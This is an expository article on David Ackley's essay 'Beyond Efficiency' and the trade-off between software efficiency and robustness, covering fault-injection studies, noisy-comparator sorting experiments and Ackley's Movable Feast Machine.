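# David Ackley's "Beyond Efficiency" and the argument against software built only for correctness and efficiency

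## What "Beyond Efficiency" argues

David Ackley's *Beyond Efficiency* is a three-page essay about why computers break so easily. Ackley puts much of the blame on the habit of making software as efficient as possible, which most programmers regard as a virtue. The essay appeared in October 2013 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Ackley was then an associate professor of computer science at the University of New Mexico. His research has covered machine learning, computer security and artificial life, the study of lifelike behavior in programs and machines.

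The essay calls for "safer" computing, by which Ackley means dependable machines in general, such as phones, cars and medical equipment. He wants these machines to be robust, meaning they keep giving useful results, with limited damage, when parts fail or inputs are unexpected or hostile.

### The perfect logician

Most computers use a design named after the mathematician John von Neumann. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out, stores the result and moves on to the next. A program is therefore one long chain of steps, and each step relies on the earlier ones being right.

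Ackley describes a division of labor that developed around this plan: "Reliability is a hardware problem; desirability is a software problem." Engineers would build a "perfect logician", a machine that follows any recipe flawlessly, and programmers would write recipes worth following. The engineers pursued perfection through redundancy, meaning extra parts, copies or repeated work that can expose or repair an error. An analog machine of the period could aim a gun with fewer than ten amplifiers. Early digital machines used thousands for similar work, because they devoted a whole wire to a single bit and put amplifiers everywhere to remove errors. Programmers had slow and very expensive computers, so they learned to write programs without wasted steps.

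Ackley calls the result CEO software, short for "Correctness and Efficiency Only." The people who write it assume that the machine running it never makes errors. He admits that he states this attitude categorically for emphasis, and few programmers would agree with it in that form.

In "Beyond Efficiency" (2013), Ackley asked computer scientists to study and teach the trade-off between efficiency and robustness, and he mentioned a clean-slate architecture as one of several lines of research. He went further in a 2016 paper, where he proposed abandoning "hardware determinism", a term the 2013 essay does not use for the guarantee that hardware follows its logic flawlessly or halts. The Computing Community Consortium (2016) carried that proposal on its blog.

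### The argument

The case has four steps.

1. Robustness requires redundancy. A machine can notice or repair a wrong result only if it has something to check the result against.
2. Efficiency eliminates redundancy. To someone optimizing a program, a second copy or a repeated calculation is waste.
3. Efficient programs also reuse stored results and share memory and processors, and a fault can spread along each of these routes.
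4. So the more CEO software a system holds, the more breakable it gets.

Suppose a company's computer calculates an exchange rate every morning and stores it for the billing, stock and payroll programs to use. This saves two calculations, but if a fault changes the stored rate from 1.10 to 1.60, all three programs produce wrong results. Each program's logic is correct, and because the programs agree with one another, nothing looks wrong. If each program had calculated the rate itself, the fault would have affected only one result, which would not have matched the other two.

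Ackley writes that a single fault in an optimized machine could corrupt behavior indefinitely, though he adds that this is unlikely with random faults and "a fact of life" with hostile ones. In the example, a stray bit flip lasts until the next morning's calculation, but an intruder who can change the rate can probably also change the program that calculates it.

Ackley argues that the risk persists because the author of optimized code is responsible only for its logical correctness, and someone else bears the consequences when a fault occurs. He quotes a group of fault-tolerance researchers who had themselves optimized the fault-free case "with relish" and had come to think the practice dangerous.

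The first three steps describe what happens once a fault is present, while the fourth is about the amount of software. The fourth therefore needs the further premise that adding software adds to the number of things depending on the same few parts. *Bug propagation and debugging in asymmetric software structures* offers some support for this premise. It maps the dependencies among software components, including packages in Linux distributions, and concludes from the shape of the network that software is fragile when a single random component fails.

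Steps one and two hold up better, though the overhead of redundancy varies widely. Huang and Li (2026), in *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication*, built a tool that duplicates a program's instructions at compile time and compares the copies' results at run time. This catches temporary hardware errors that would otherwise corrupt the output unnoticed. On a standard set of parallel programs, the protection added 162.79% to running time on average. When Huang and Li had a language model choose how many threads each part of a program should use, the overhead fell to 59.84% with no loss of error detection. More than half of the apparent slowdown from robustness therefore came from poor tuning. Ackley's trade-off is real for a well-tuned program, but many programs are not well tuned and could be made both more robust and more efficient.

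In Ackley's card-sorting demonstration, three algorithms occasionally receive random answers when comparing cards, and the slow one leaves far fewer cards out of place than the two fast ones.

### Concessions and research agenda

Ackley acknowledges that software built only for correctness and efficiency (CEO software) runs much of computing, "often with great success". He says leaving reliability to hardware worked well when paid staff watched the machines and programs were small enough to debug. Data centers already benefit from planned redundancy, but he complains that the techniques rarely reach the mass market. He also grants that efficiency is decisive when demand exceeds resources. His laptop sorted a billion items in under ten minutes with a fast algorithm, while the slow one would have needed years.

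Ackley doubts that a shopping list needs the same treatment. He points out that many computers are idle most of the time and could have been checking their work. Much of his argument depends on this point, because redundancy takes little away from other work only when a computer has spare capacity. Even then, redundancy uses energy that an idle phone would save, and the essay doesn't consider this.

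The essay closes by proposing work for other researchers. Ackley wants measures of software quality to include how much correctness degrades under various kinds of fault. He would also like a theorem on the trade-off, modeled on Brewer's theorem about databases spread over several machines. Brewer's theorem says that when the network between the machines fails, the database must either turn some requests away or risk giving out-of-date answers. It treats these failures as all-or-nothing, and Ackley wants a version that allows for degrees of failure. He also proposes programs that trade speed for robustness as conditions change, running efficiently while the hardware works properly and switching to slower, more careful methods when errors appear. Some systems in the 1990s already did this, using rules of thumb to detect failures.

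The most developed idea on his list is self-stabilization, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1974. A self-stabilizing system returns to correct behavior from any state, and nobody has to detect the fault first. In a small version of Dijkstra's example, three machines in a ring, A, B and C, must take turns using a printer. Each holds a number from 0 to 3, and one machine acts at a time.

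- A has the turn when its number equals C's. After printing, it adds one to its number, and 3 rolls over to 0.
- B has the turn when its number differs from A's. After printing, it copies A's number.
- C has the turn when its number differs from B's. After printing, it copies B's number.

When all three machines are at 2, only A has the turn. It prints and changes its number to 3, which gives the turn to B, then to C, and so on around the ring. Suppose a fault changes B's number to 0 while all three are at 2. The numbers are then 2, 0, 2, and all three machines have the turn at once. If B acts first, it copies A and the numbers return to 2, 2, 2. If C acts first, the numbers become 2, 0, 0 and only B has the turn. If A acts first, they become 3, 0, 2 and both B and C have the turn, but after either one acts, only one machine does. In every case, the ring recovers within two moves without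 any machine checking for errors.

For a moment, though, more than one machine had permission to print. Ackley points out that combining a self-stabilizing program with CEO software takes extra work, because the program's output can be wrong while it recovers and CEO software cannot tolerate wrong input even briefly.

### How brittle ordinary programs are

The idea that one small error can ruin software also owes a lot to Dijkstra, who said in a 1988 lecture that changing a single bit can have "the most drastic consequences". In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) tested this idea by disturbing ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines as they ran. In each run they changed one value once, either adding 1 to an integer or flipping a true/false value. For a fixed set of inputs, they tried every such change at every moment it could occur and checked the whole output each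 time.

Of 2,917,701 disturbed runs, 67.76% still gave a fully correct result. The average over programs was 66% for integers and 37% for true/false values, with a very wide spread. These are some of the results:

| Program | Correct after adding 1 to an integer | Correct after flipping a true/false value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector for images | 94% | 72% |
| Polynomial root-finder | 90% | 84% |
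| Quicksort | 77% | 47% |
| File compressor | 76% | 0.8% |
| Linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
| MD5 hash function | 29% | 1% |

The programs survived for different reasons. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, and divides the list into smaller and larger items, and any pivot will work. The edge detector averages the brightness of neighboring pixels, so a small error in one of them disappears. The root-finder repeats its calculation until the answer fits, so a bad step only delays it, much as in Dijkstra's ring. This slack remained after programmers had finished optimizing, even though they had not put it there to guard against faults. That suggests efficiency eliminates less redundancy in practice than the second step of the argument implies.

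Danglot and colleagues warn that their figures may be too high, because some inputs were too easy. Skipping part of a loop in the MD5 program did no harm with strings of 100 characters but broke the result with 10,000. Quicksort survived only 21% and 15% of flips in the two true/false tests that ran most often. This matters for Ackley because, in the usual layout of quicksort, those tests compare a list item with the pivot, and a wrong comparison is exactly the fault in his card-sorting test. Danglot and colleagues counted an output as right or wrong, while Ackley's idea of robustness gives credit for being only slightly wrong.

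Permanent damage to the code gives a lower figure, though not a negligible one. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), a team of five that included two researchers from Ackley's university, randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, changing only code that the programs' tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

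*Software Entropy* (2026) treats the survival of many altered versions as a sign of permissive tests, and considers this generally undesirable. Schulte and colleagues had anticipated that objection. Their four sorting programs, whose tests covered every instruction, tolerated an average of 26.7% of alterations, compared with 43.7% for real-world systems programs with much patchier tests. Weak tests may well explain part of that gap, but about a quarter of alterations were harmless even when the tests covered every instruction. The team also checked 35 surviving versions of bubble sort, the slow algorithm in Ackley's test, by hand, and all 35 still met the specification. Bubble sort was no more tolerant than quicksort, withstanding 27.3% of changes to its source code compared with quicksort's 28.9%.

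Langdon (2024) reports that C and C++ programs show similar tolerance, and that deeply nested code tends to have more of it. This happens because operations lose information. Comparing two large numbers, for example, yields only a yes or a no, so many errors in the numbers disappear at that point. The more operations lie between an error and the output, the less likely the error is to affect the output. Langdon also sees a drawback, because the same masking makes bugs in deeply nested software hard to find.

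Real hardware faults can be more disruptive than any of these changes. In *CHAOS*, Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues (2026) injected random bit faults into a simulated processor running eight small C programs. Faults in the caches, the small fast memories that keep recently used instructions and data close to the processor, mostly crashed the program. Faults in main memory rarely did, and mostly either had no effect or produced wrong output without warning. A plain explanation for the difference is that a cache holds what the program is using right now, while most of main memory does not. The result may therefore give Ackley less support than it seems to, even though a cache is an efficiency device of the kind the third step is about.

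Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) cites a study by Cho in which over 80% of bit flips had no detectable effect on a program's behavior. But *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of errors in a production-class graphics processor, found that fewer than 40% of bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit. Experiments that flip one bit, or add one to an integer, therefore probably use errors that are too mild.

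All of this concerns accidents, but Ackley's stronger claim is about attackers. Random disturbance is a poor guide to attacks because it measures an average over places and moments, while an attacker picks the worst ones. In quicksort, 3 of the 41 integer points that Danglot and colleagues tested broke the output every time they were disturbed. Across all ten programs, they classed 366 of 1,221 integer points as fragile, which in practice means that a disturbance there always or usually ruins the result. Each run also started afresh, so the experiments couldn't show the effects of lasting corruption, which Ackley calls a fact of life. *Operational resilience* (2015) gives some idea of how much targeting matters. In its model of 117 linked packages from a standard Ubuntu Linux installation, the network withstood unguided failures significantly better than guided attacks, because many of the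 packages that failed in the unguided case were unimportant. Danglot and colleagues suggest that a defender could randomly vary the values from run to run at points where disturbance is harmless, which would make the program harder for an attacker to predict.

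## The card-sorting experiment and later tests of it

Ackley's evidence for a trade-off between efficiency and robustness is a small sorting experiment in which bubble sort, an inefficient algorithm, had the advantage in robustness. Programmers usually judge a sorting algorithm by how few comparisons it needs, and bubble sort does badly by that standard. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that it had "nothing to recommend it, except a catchy name", a remark quoted in Astrachan's history of the algorithm, *Bubble Sort*.

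### Three algorithms and one mistake

In a hypothetical example, five cards start in the order 4, 5, 2, 1, 3. The first comparison of the 4 with the 1 gives the wrong answer, and every other comparison is right.

Bubble sort moves along the row, compares each card with its neighbor and swaps the two if they are out of order. The simplest version makes as many passes as there are cards. The first pass gives 4, 2, 1, 3, 5. In the second, the 4 moves past the 2, but the wrong answer keeps it from moving past the 1, so the pass ends with 2, 4, 1, 3, 5. The third pass compares the same two cards again, gets the right answer and produces 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. The fourth puts all the cards in order. A mistake in the last pass would have stayed, but it would only have swapped two neighbors.

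Quicksort uses the 4 as its pivot to split the other cards into a lower and a higher pile, then sorts each pile the same way. The wrong answer puts the 1 in the higher pile with the 5. Quicksort never compares cards across the two piles again, so the result is 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, with four cards out of place.

Merge sort sorts each half of the row separately, giving 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3. It then compares the first cards of the two halves, takes the lower one and repeats. If the comparison between 4 and 1 gives the wrong answer, merge sort takes the 4 first and produces 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, again with four cards out of place.

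Bubble sort's repair depends on comparisons that a good programmer would remove. Each pass moves the highest remaining card to its final place, so a common improvement makes every pass one comparison shorter than the last. With that improvement, the same mistake leaves the cards in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5.

Faulty comparisons can do much more damage in long lists. *Robust-Sorting and Applications to Ulam-Median* (2025) considers lists in which comparisons involving a few items are unreliable. One such item can make merge sort put a whole block of items on the wrong side of it, and quicksort may choose one as its pivot.

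### Ackley's results

Ackley sorted 1,000 shuffled decks of 52 cards with standard versions of quicksort and merge sort, and with a "totally unoptimized" bubble sort. All three used the same comparator, the component that decides which of two cards comes first, and it gave a random answer on 10% of comparisons. He scored the results by positional error, the sum of the distances between each card's final place and its proper place. A perfectly sorted deck scores 0, and a reversed deck scores the maximum of 1,352. A randomly ordered deck scores (52² − 1)/3 on average, or 901, so a score near 900 is no better than random order.

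The essay gives the scores for this test only as a bar chart. The programmer Kyle Beechly (2024) repeated the test in *tensort*, a sorting library, and got average scores of 202 for quicksort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort. The two fast algorithms left the deck with more than a fifth of the disorder of a random deck. A deck with two pairs of neighboring cards swapped would get the same score as bubble sort.

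Bubble sort did this despite receiving far more wrong answers. If a random answer is a coin flip, about 5% of all answers are wrong. This is approximate because Ackley's comparator could also call two different cards equal. Merge sort needs about 234 comparisons for 52 cards, so it gets about 12 wrong answers per deck. A bubble sort that makes 52 full passes needs 2,652 comparisons and gets about 133 wrong answers.

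In a second test, Ackley kept the random answers and also made the comparator repeat its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quicksort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650.

Part of bubble sort's lead here is probably luck, because the fault happens to suit the algorithm. Once a deck is nearly sorted, bubble sort should almost always leave the two cards alone, so repeating the last answer usually does no harm. In merge sort the right answer varies from one comparison to the next, so a repeated answer is wrong about half the time, which brings the share of wrong answers to more than a quarter.

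### The voting fix

Ackley also found that quicksort and merge sort "become competitive with bubble" in the first test if they make each comparison six times and use the most common answer. He dismissed this as a "cheap hack", but it cuts the error rate from 5% for a single comparison to about 0.12%, assuming that failed comparisons return random answers and ties are broken at random. Five comparisons would give the same rate, so the sixth doesn't improve accuracy.

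Six-fold voting raises merge sort's total to about 1,400 comparisons, close to the 1,326 that an ordinary bubble sort with shortened passes makes. Ackley's bubble sort probably made twice that number, since an earlier edition of the documentation for *Tensort* describes a bubble sort that mirrors his and makes full passes. Merge sort with voting may therefore have needed about half as many comparisons as Ackley's bubble sort.

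So the redundancy can go in the component that fails, and the algorithm that uses it can stay efficient. Lecture slides from Princeton University give a lower limit on the comparisons any such sorting algorithm needs, which works out to about 222 for 52 cards. Merge sort uses 234, so nearly all the redundancy in the six-fold version is in the voting. Ackley criticizes this old division of labor, in which an efficient program runs on top of a reliable component.

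Voting even beats bubble sort by a stricter standard, the share of decks that end up in perfect order. On the same assumptions, about three-quarters of decks would come out of the six-fold merge sort perfectly sorted. Fewer than one in ten would come out of bubble sort that way, because its last full pass makes 51 comparisons and any wrong answer among them leaves two cards out of order. In a follow-up study, *Comparison Criticality in Sorting Algorithms*, Jones and Ackley (2014) found that the choice of error measure can change which comparisons matter most. Positional error suits a shopping list, where nearly sorted is good enough, but is much less suitable when a program will later search the list on the assumption that it is in order.

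Ackley objects that voting assumes faults are independent, meaning that whether one occurs does not depend on earlier ones, so that repeating an operation can correct them. Real faults often come in bursts, and a mistaken person gives the same wrong directions however often a driver asks. Ackley's second test supports the objection, since both fast algorithms scored over 250 even with six votes. On the coin-flip assumption, voting would cut merge sort's wrong answers only from about 27% to about 8%, because the first few votes often repeat the answer to the previous comparison. A programmer who knew about this fault could present the two cards in the opposite order on every other vote so that repeated answers would cancel out, but this would again fix only one known fault, which is the kind of solution Ackley criticizes.

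Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study the case of the mistaken person, in which comparing the same two items again always gives the same answer, right or wrong. Repeating a comparison and taking the majority answer therefore doesn't help, and no algorithm can reliably sort the list perfectly, however long it runs. Their algorithm, RiffleSort, does as well as any algorithm can, up to a constant factor, provided that fewer than a quarter of pairs give wrong answers. The average distance between an item and its proper position stays below a fixed limit, however long the list is.

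RiffleSort is also fast. Its running time grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the length of the list, as merge sort's does. Bubble sort's grows with n², so doubling the list quadruples the work. RiffleSort starts with a small, roughly sorted list and adds the other items in batches, searching for the approximate place of each. After each batch, it tidies the list locally before errors build up. It doesn't need to repeat comparisons because it compares an item with many different items, and the errors in those comparisons are independent. The result concerns growth rates, so it doesn't show that RiffleSort would beat bubble sort on 52 cards, but it does show that an algorithm can handle correlated faults of this kind without being slow.

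### Tensort and Robustsort

Beechly set out to build a robust sort that runs in n log n time without using Ackley's hack. His first design, Tensort, cuts the list into small groups and bubble sorts each one. It records the highest item in each group, then groups and sorts those records in the same way, adding layers until one small group remains at the top. To produce the output, it repeatedly removes the highest remaining item and re-sorts the few small groups this affects. Bubble sort is fast enough here because it never handles more than a few items at once.

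Robustsort uses groups of three, in which a mistake can move an item at most two places. It sorts each group by two different methods and accepts the order if the two results match. If they don't, a third method acts as referee. The "Magic" versions use a stronger referee, which runs two trial-and-error methods until both give the same order. The "Recursive" versions use Robustsort itself to sort the larger groups.

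These are the average positional errors with 10% random answers, and the running times for the longer list:

| Algorithm | Error, 52 cards | Error, 2,048 items | Time, 2,048 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | 202 | 269,252 | 0.002 seconds |
| Merge sort | 201 | 319,199 | 0.003 seconds |
| Tensort | 51 | 34,223 | 0.057 seconds |
| Basic Robustsort | 11 | 18,025 | 0.039 seconds |
| Basic Magic Robustsort | 1 | 3,255 | 0.047 seconds |
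| Recursive Magic Robustsort | not given | 1,824 | 0.249 seconds |
| Bubble sort | 4 | 707 | 67.2 seconds |

A random order of 2,048 items would score about 1.4 million, so merge sort again leaves a little over a fifth of the disorder. Recursive Magic Robustsort produces over 99% less error than merge sort but takes about 90 times as long. Bubble sort reduces the error further but takes 270 times as long as Recursive Magic Robustsort. The measured times probably exaggerate bubble sort's slowness. It ran about 25,000 times as long as merge sort but makes only about 200 times as many comparisons on a list of this length, so much of the difference must come from how the program was written.

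This weakens the trade-off considerably. Ackley's experiment compares two algorithms with almost no redundancy to one with a great deal, and leaves out everything in between. Every robust version in Beechly's table still takes at least 13 times as long as merge sort. But that is a multiple of a short running time, and robustness doesn't require an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the list's length.

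Plain voting would probably do better still. With eleven votes per comparison, merge sort would need about 220,000 comparisons to sort 2,048 items, against 4.2 million for bubble sort, and would sort about nine lists in ten perfectly if the faults were independent. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) shows that the number of votes per comparison needs to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. A cleverer algorithm avoids even that increase, sorting n items correctly with high probability in a number of comparisons proportional to n log n.

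Beechly's methods all use the same faulty comparator, so checking whether they agree in effect repeats comparisons and has the same weakness. When Beechly added the comparator that repeats itself, Recursive Magic Robustsort scored 292, compared with 747 for merge sort and 97 for bubble sort. That is no better than the "over 250" that Ackley reported for voting, so neither approach matched bubble sort under this fault.

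### Slowness, short moves and checking

Ackley attributes bubble sort's success to its repeated comparisons, which repair many faults, and its short moves, which limit the damage from the remaining faults. Tests of other algorithms help separate the effects of these two properties from each other and from the effect of slowness.

Being slow is not enough to make a sorting algorithm robust to faulty comparisons. In *Which sorting algorithm is most robust to noisy comparisons?*, Anirudh Ajith (2025) sorted lists of 100 numbers with eight algorithms while adding random noise to the comparisons. Cocktail shaker sort, a variant of bubble sort that makes passes in alternating directions, came first, and bubble sort came third. Merge sort, quicksort and heapsort, which are fast, came next. Selection sort and insertion sort, which are both slow, took the last two places.

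In *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (2009), Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári had already found insertion sort slow and inaccurate. On lists of 50 numbers, merge sort was more accurate than insertion sort, selection sort, heapsort and quicksort, and needed fewer comparisons than any of them. Bubble sort was more accurate than merge sort but needed many more comparisons.

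Insertion sort is the most useful of these cases because, like bubble sort, it moves items one place at a time. It slides each new card left past higher cards until it meets a lower one. If a wrong comparison stops a low card too early, the algorithm never goes back to move it, and later cards that belong further left stop when they reach it. Moving cards one place at a time therefore doesn't help much when the algorithm can't correct earlier mistakes.

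Swapping only neighbors does help when checking continues. Geissmann and Penna (2016), in *Sort well with energy-constrained comparisons*, compared two simple algorithms that never stop comparing. One picks random neighbors and swaps them if they compare as out of order, and the other does the same with any two items. The second makes faster progress at first, but the first ends up with the better order. Suppose that 51 of 52 items are identical, one is higher, and 5% of comparisons between it and the others are wrong. The formulas in the paper imply that in the long run the high item is in its proper place about 95% of the time with neighbor swaps, but only about 27% of the time with swaps over any distance, because a single wrong comparison can then move it across the whole list.

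The paper also offers a remedy that nearly answers Ackley's question about how far to drive on doubtful directions. If two items are k places apart, the algorithm compares them k times and swaps them only if every comparison supports the swap. In the long run, this gives exactly the same quality of result as swapping neighbors, and in the paper's experiments it progressed faster. Long moves are safe if the evidence for them grows with the distance. But the proof assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a comparator that keeps repeating the same error.

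Other successful methods also make long moves after a lot of checking. *Resilient Computing with Reinforcement Learning on a Dynamical System* (Faust, Aimone and colleagues, 2018) cites Ackley's essay and tests a sorting program that learned by trial and error which moves reduce disorder. Before each move, the program evaluates moving any item to any position in the list. With 100 items and 5% wrong comparisons, its average error was 0.5, compared with 8.9 for bubble sort and 255.8 for quicksort. These figures measure differences between the values in the final and correct lists, so they aren't comparable with positional error. The learned program made 311 moves on average, while bubble sort made 9,836. On lists of 10 items, though, bubble sort had a slightly lower error, 3.1 against 5.3.

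The most robust method that Elmenreich and colleagues tested was a round-robin tournament, which compares every pair of items once and moves nothing until the end, when it ranks the items by their number of wins. For 50 items this takes 1,225 comparisons. A wrong answer takes a point from one item and gives it to another, but 48 other results still count toward the rank of each. The method is robust because each item's final place depends on many comparisons, none of which can decide it alone. Repetition itself cannot be the source of the robustness, since the tournament never compares the same pair twice.

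Continual checking is also valuable when the comparisons are accurate but the right order keeps changing, as in a ranking of chess players. *Quadratic Time Algorithms Appear to be Optimal for Sorting Evolving Data* (2018) reported experiments showing that slow algorithms can do better than faster ones in this setting. Giakkoupis, Kiwi and Los then proved in *Naively Sorting Evolving Data is Optimal and Robust* (2024) that swapping random neighbors whenever they are out of order keeps the list as close to the true order as any algorithm can, up to a constant factor. This method is slow to reach that state from a badly scrambled list, but running quicksort first removes most of the delay. As in RiffleSort, long moves do most of the sorting and short moves keep the list in order.

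Checking therefore matters most, and short moves limit the harm from mistakes that checking misses. Bubble sort is slow because it does both inefficiently. Its better score with the repeating comparator is the best remaining evidence for short moves, since that fault undermines voting and agreement between methods.

All of these tests leave the items intact. In *Experimental and Analytical Analysis of Sorting Algorithms Error Criticality*, Lunardi, Quinn and colleagues (2017) put graphics processors in a neutron beam while they ran quicksort, merge sort and radix sort. Some outputs contained values that did not belong in the list, and some runs crashed or hung. Bubble sort's repeated comparisons cannot recover a value that radiation has changed, and a program that runs longer is more likely to be damaged because it is exposed for longer. The team identified the error patterns that mattered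 most to the final application and added checks for them. The checks took as little as 16% of the running time and cut the rate of output errors about tenfold.

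## Robust-first machines and what Ackley says they mean for AI

Ackley's card-sorting experiment compared programs without changing the computer's design, but by then he had spent several years working on a new kind of computer. In *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, Ackley (2016) argued that engineers should give up hardware determinism, the guarantee that a machine never passes on an error. He wants to replace it with best-effort computing, in which hardware and software are meant to produce correct results but don't guarantee them. Software would have to help with reliability, for instance by checking its own work in spare moments. In exchange, it could run on machines much larger than any deterministic one.

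### Why determinism fails in a large enough machine

The argument concerns errors that hardware fails to detect. Suppose each unit of hardware makes p undetected errors per hour on average. Then N units running for T hours make pNT such errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−pNT).

At an invented rate of one error per billion hours, a single unit would run for about 114,000 years between errors. A million units running for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, would make one error on average and have a 63% chance of making at least one. Ten million units would make ten on average in the same time, and only about one run in 22,000 would be free of errors. However small the error rate is, a big enough machine running for long enough will probably pass a wrong result to software that assumes perfect hardware. Ackley adds that this already worries people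 who build supercomputers.

The obvious objection is that engineers can lower p by adding redundancy. John von Neumann worked out how in "Probabilistic Logics", presented in lectures in 1952 and published in 1956. Ackley's 2011 lecture slides, *Robustness in computer science*, summarize the method. Three copies of a signal go into a component that outputs the majority value. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the majority component fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with a probability of about ε + 3η², because at least two of the three copies must be wrong to produce a wrong majority. With η at 5% and ε at 1%, the error falls to 1.75%, and a second round of voting brings it to about 1.1%. Because the last component can always fail, the error cannot fall below 1% unless the machine spreads its answer over several lines and takes the majority of those. In this version of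 the scheme, errors grow if the components fail more than about 8% of the time.

When errors are rare, a small amount of redundancy can catch nearly all of them. Suppose every unit in the million-unit machine had a twin doing the same work, and a reliable circuit compared their results. An error could go undetected only if both twins failed in the same hour. If their failures were independent, the machine would run for more than 100 million years before the expected number of undetected errors reached one. Doubling the hardware would make undetected errors at least a billion times rarer.

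Ackley accepts the objection for any machine whose maximum size is known in advance. Engineers can make such a machine "as reliable as we like", he writes, but if its owners keep adding units, it will eventually become too large for whatever error rate the engineers chose. His argument is about machines with no size limit, and he rules out the reply that some limit is big enough in practice.

That answers the objection in principle but makes the argument much less urgent. Each extra copy divides the error rate by a large factor, so the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the machine's size. The argument proves that no fixed design stays deterministic at every size, but whether determinism becomes too expensive at any size people will want to build depends on real error rates and on how often faults hit both twins together. A design flaw would hit both, which is the same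 problem Ackley raised against voting in the card test.

### The Movable Feast Machine

Ackley calls his requirement indefinite scalability. A design meets it if people can extend the machine to any size without re-engineering it. A lack of money, land, power or cooling may limit the machine's size, but the design itself must not.

This excludes a lot of ordinary engineering, including a central clock, because its signal can travel no faster than light, and a unique address for every part, because addresses of a fixed length run out. The Internet as people normally use it fails this test, even though its newer addressing system allows for more than 10³⁸ addresses. The machine also cannot start up or reset all at once, because its owners will be using it long before they finish building it. Ackley defends this strictness by arguing that fixed limits cause trouble well before anyone reaches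 them. For example, globally unique names need a central authority to manage them and give impostors something to forge.

Ackley's main attempt to meet the requirement is the Movable Feast Machine. *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing* (Ackley, Cannon and Williams, 2013) describes it at length. An earlier paper on the idea, with Daniel Cannon, won a prize for "Most Outrageous Opinion" at a 2011 workshop on operating systems.

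The machine consists of identical tiles, each connected only to its immediate neighbors. A tile is a small conventional computer that treats part of its memory as a grid of sites. A site is either empty or holds an "atom", a small packet of data with a type. All the tiles run the same control program, which repeats these steps:

1. The tile picks one of its sites at random.
2. If the area around that site extends into another tile, the two must not change the shared part at the same time. The tile therefore has to get a lock on it first, and neighboring tiles race each other for these locks.
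3. The tile runs a short function that depends on the type of atom at the chosen site. The function can read and change only the surrounding area, called the event window, which holds a few thousand bits.
4. The tile sends any changes near its edge to its neighbor, so that their copies of the shared sites agree, and releases the lock.

Each event is deterministic, because the function is ordinary code. But an event is short and affects only its own window, and the function cannot rely on the window still holding what it held last time. The computation is made up of many short chains of dependent steps, rather than the one long chain of a conventional program.

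Ackley and his colleagues wrote a programming language called ulam for these functions. One of the simplest examples is the Fork Bomb, an atom that copies itself into a random adjacent site and overwrites whatever was there.

A more useful atom in the 2011 slides, DReg, controls how crowded the grid is. At each event it looks at one random neighboring site. If the site is empty, it creates another DReg there with odds of 1 in 1,000 or, failing that, a filler atom with odds of 1 in 200. If the site is occupied, it deletes a DReg with odds of 1 in 10 and anything else with odds of 1 in 100. Then it moves at random.

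These odds determine how full the grid becomes. If the atoms mix well, creation and deletion balance when about a third of the sites hold filler and fewer than 1% hold a DReg. A single DReg can bring an empty grid to that state, and the same rules return the grid to it after damage, though no atom counts the population. A DReg never deletes itself, so only a fault or another kind of atom can remove the last one.

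### A sorter and a switch

Demon Horde Sort is one of the first programs Ackley's group wrote for the machine. Fixed atoms on the right side of a channel release numbers into it, and fixed atoms on the left remove them. Between them, mobile atoms called Sorters carry the numbers leftward. Each Sorter stores the last number it moved. If that number was 40 and the Sorter now meets a 70, it tries to move the 70 left and down, because large numbers belong at the bottom. If it meets a 25 next, it compares the 25 with the 70 and tries to move the 25 left and up. A regulator based on DReg keeps the number of Sorters steady.

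The numbers leave the channel in roughly the right vertical order. The width of the channel limits how finely the program can separate them, and a longer channel generally sorts better. But there is no exactly correct output, because the numbers arrive at unpredictable times. A new largest number may enter on the right just as the previous largest leaves on the left. Ackley could score his card decks against the proper order, but here he has no fixed order to use, and the 2016 paper gives no figures for sorting quality.

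Ackley described the program's weaknesses more fully in speculative fiction written under a pseudonym. *The Path to Best Effort* (Mannon, 2018) looks back on the history of computing from an imaginary conference in 2039, though its real references stop in 2018. It cites a real 2013 video in which the sorter recovers from random bit flips and from a "power outage" across two-thirds of the grid. It also calls the sorter's input and output atoms "cancerous". They survive damage by growing up and down to the edge of the grid, so they would overrun any other program nearby.

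The second program, a data switch, starts as one atom and grows into a box with insulating walls and four ports. Inside, it lays out a grid of routing atoms, which detect nearby ports and pass that information to one another. This produces a trail toward each port, and each data packet follows the trail to its destination.

The machine has no clock, so Ackley measures time in average events per site. The switch had built itself by 1,000 and was running smoothly by 2,000. At 2,500 he reset three of the four tiles underneath it. The switch began rebuilding immediately and was "almost healed" by 3,000.

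This goes well beyond the robustness of bubble sort, which can correct a bad comparison but cannot rebuild missing parts of itself. The test was still fairly easy. A reset leaves empty space, which is easier to rebuild in than space full of plausible but wrong atoms, and the tiles' control programs survived because they were in permanent memory. The switch recovered its structure, but any packets in the three tiles were presumably lost. Ackley calls the switch a toy and reports a single run, without saying how much data got through.

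### The order of priorities

Both programs put survival ahead of exact output. The University of New Mexico's *Fault Tolerance and Robustness* page says "we should put robustness first, ahead even of strict correctness and maximum efficiency", and gives two reasons, the safety of society and the ability to build really big computers. Mannon's timeline also puts robustness first, with "correct, efficient, robust" replaced by "robust, correct, efficient".

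The notes to *Beyond Efficiency by Dave Ackley* (2024), a Future of Coding podcast episode about the essay, link to a "Robust-First Computing Creed". They open with what looks like a joking paraphrase of the creed, in which a program should first avoid destroying the earth, then avoid being destroyed, then protect its data, and only then do its job.

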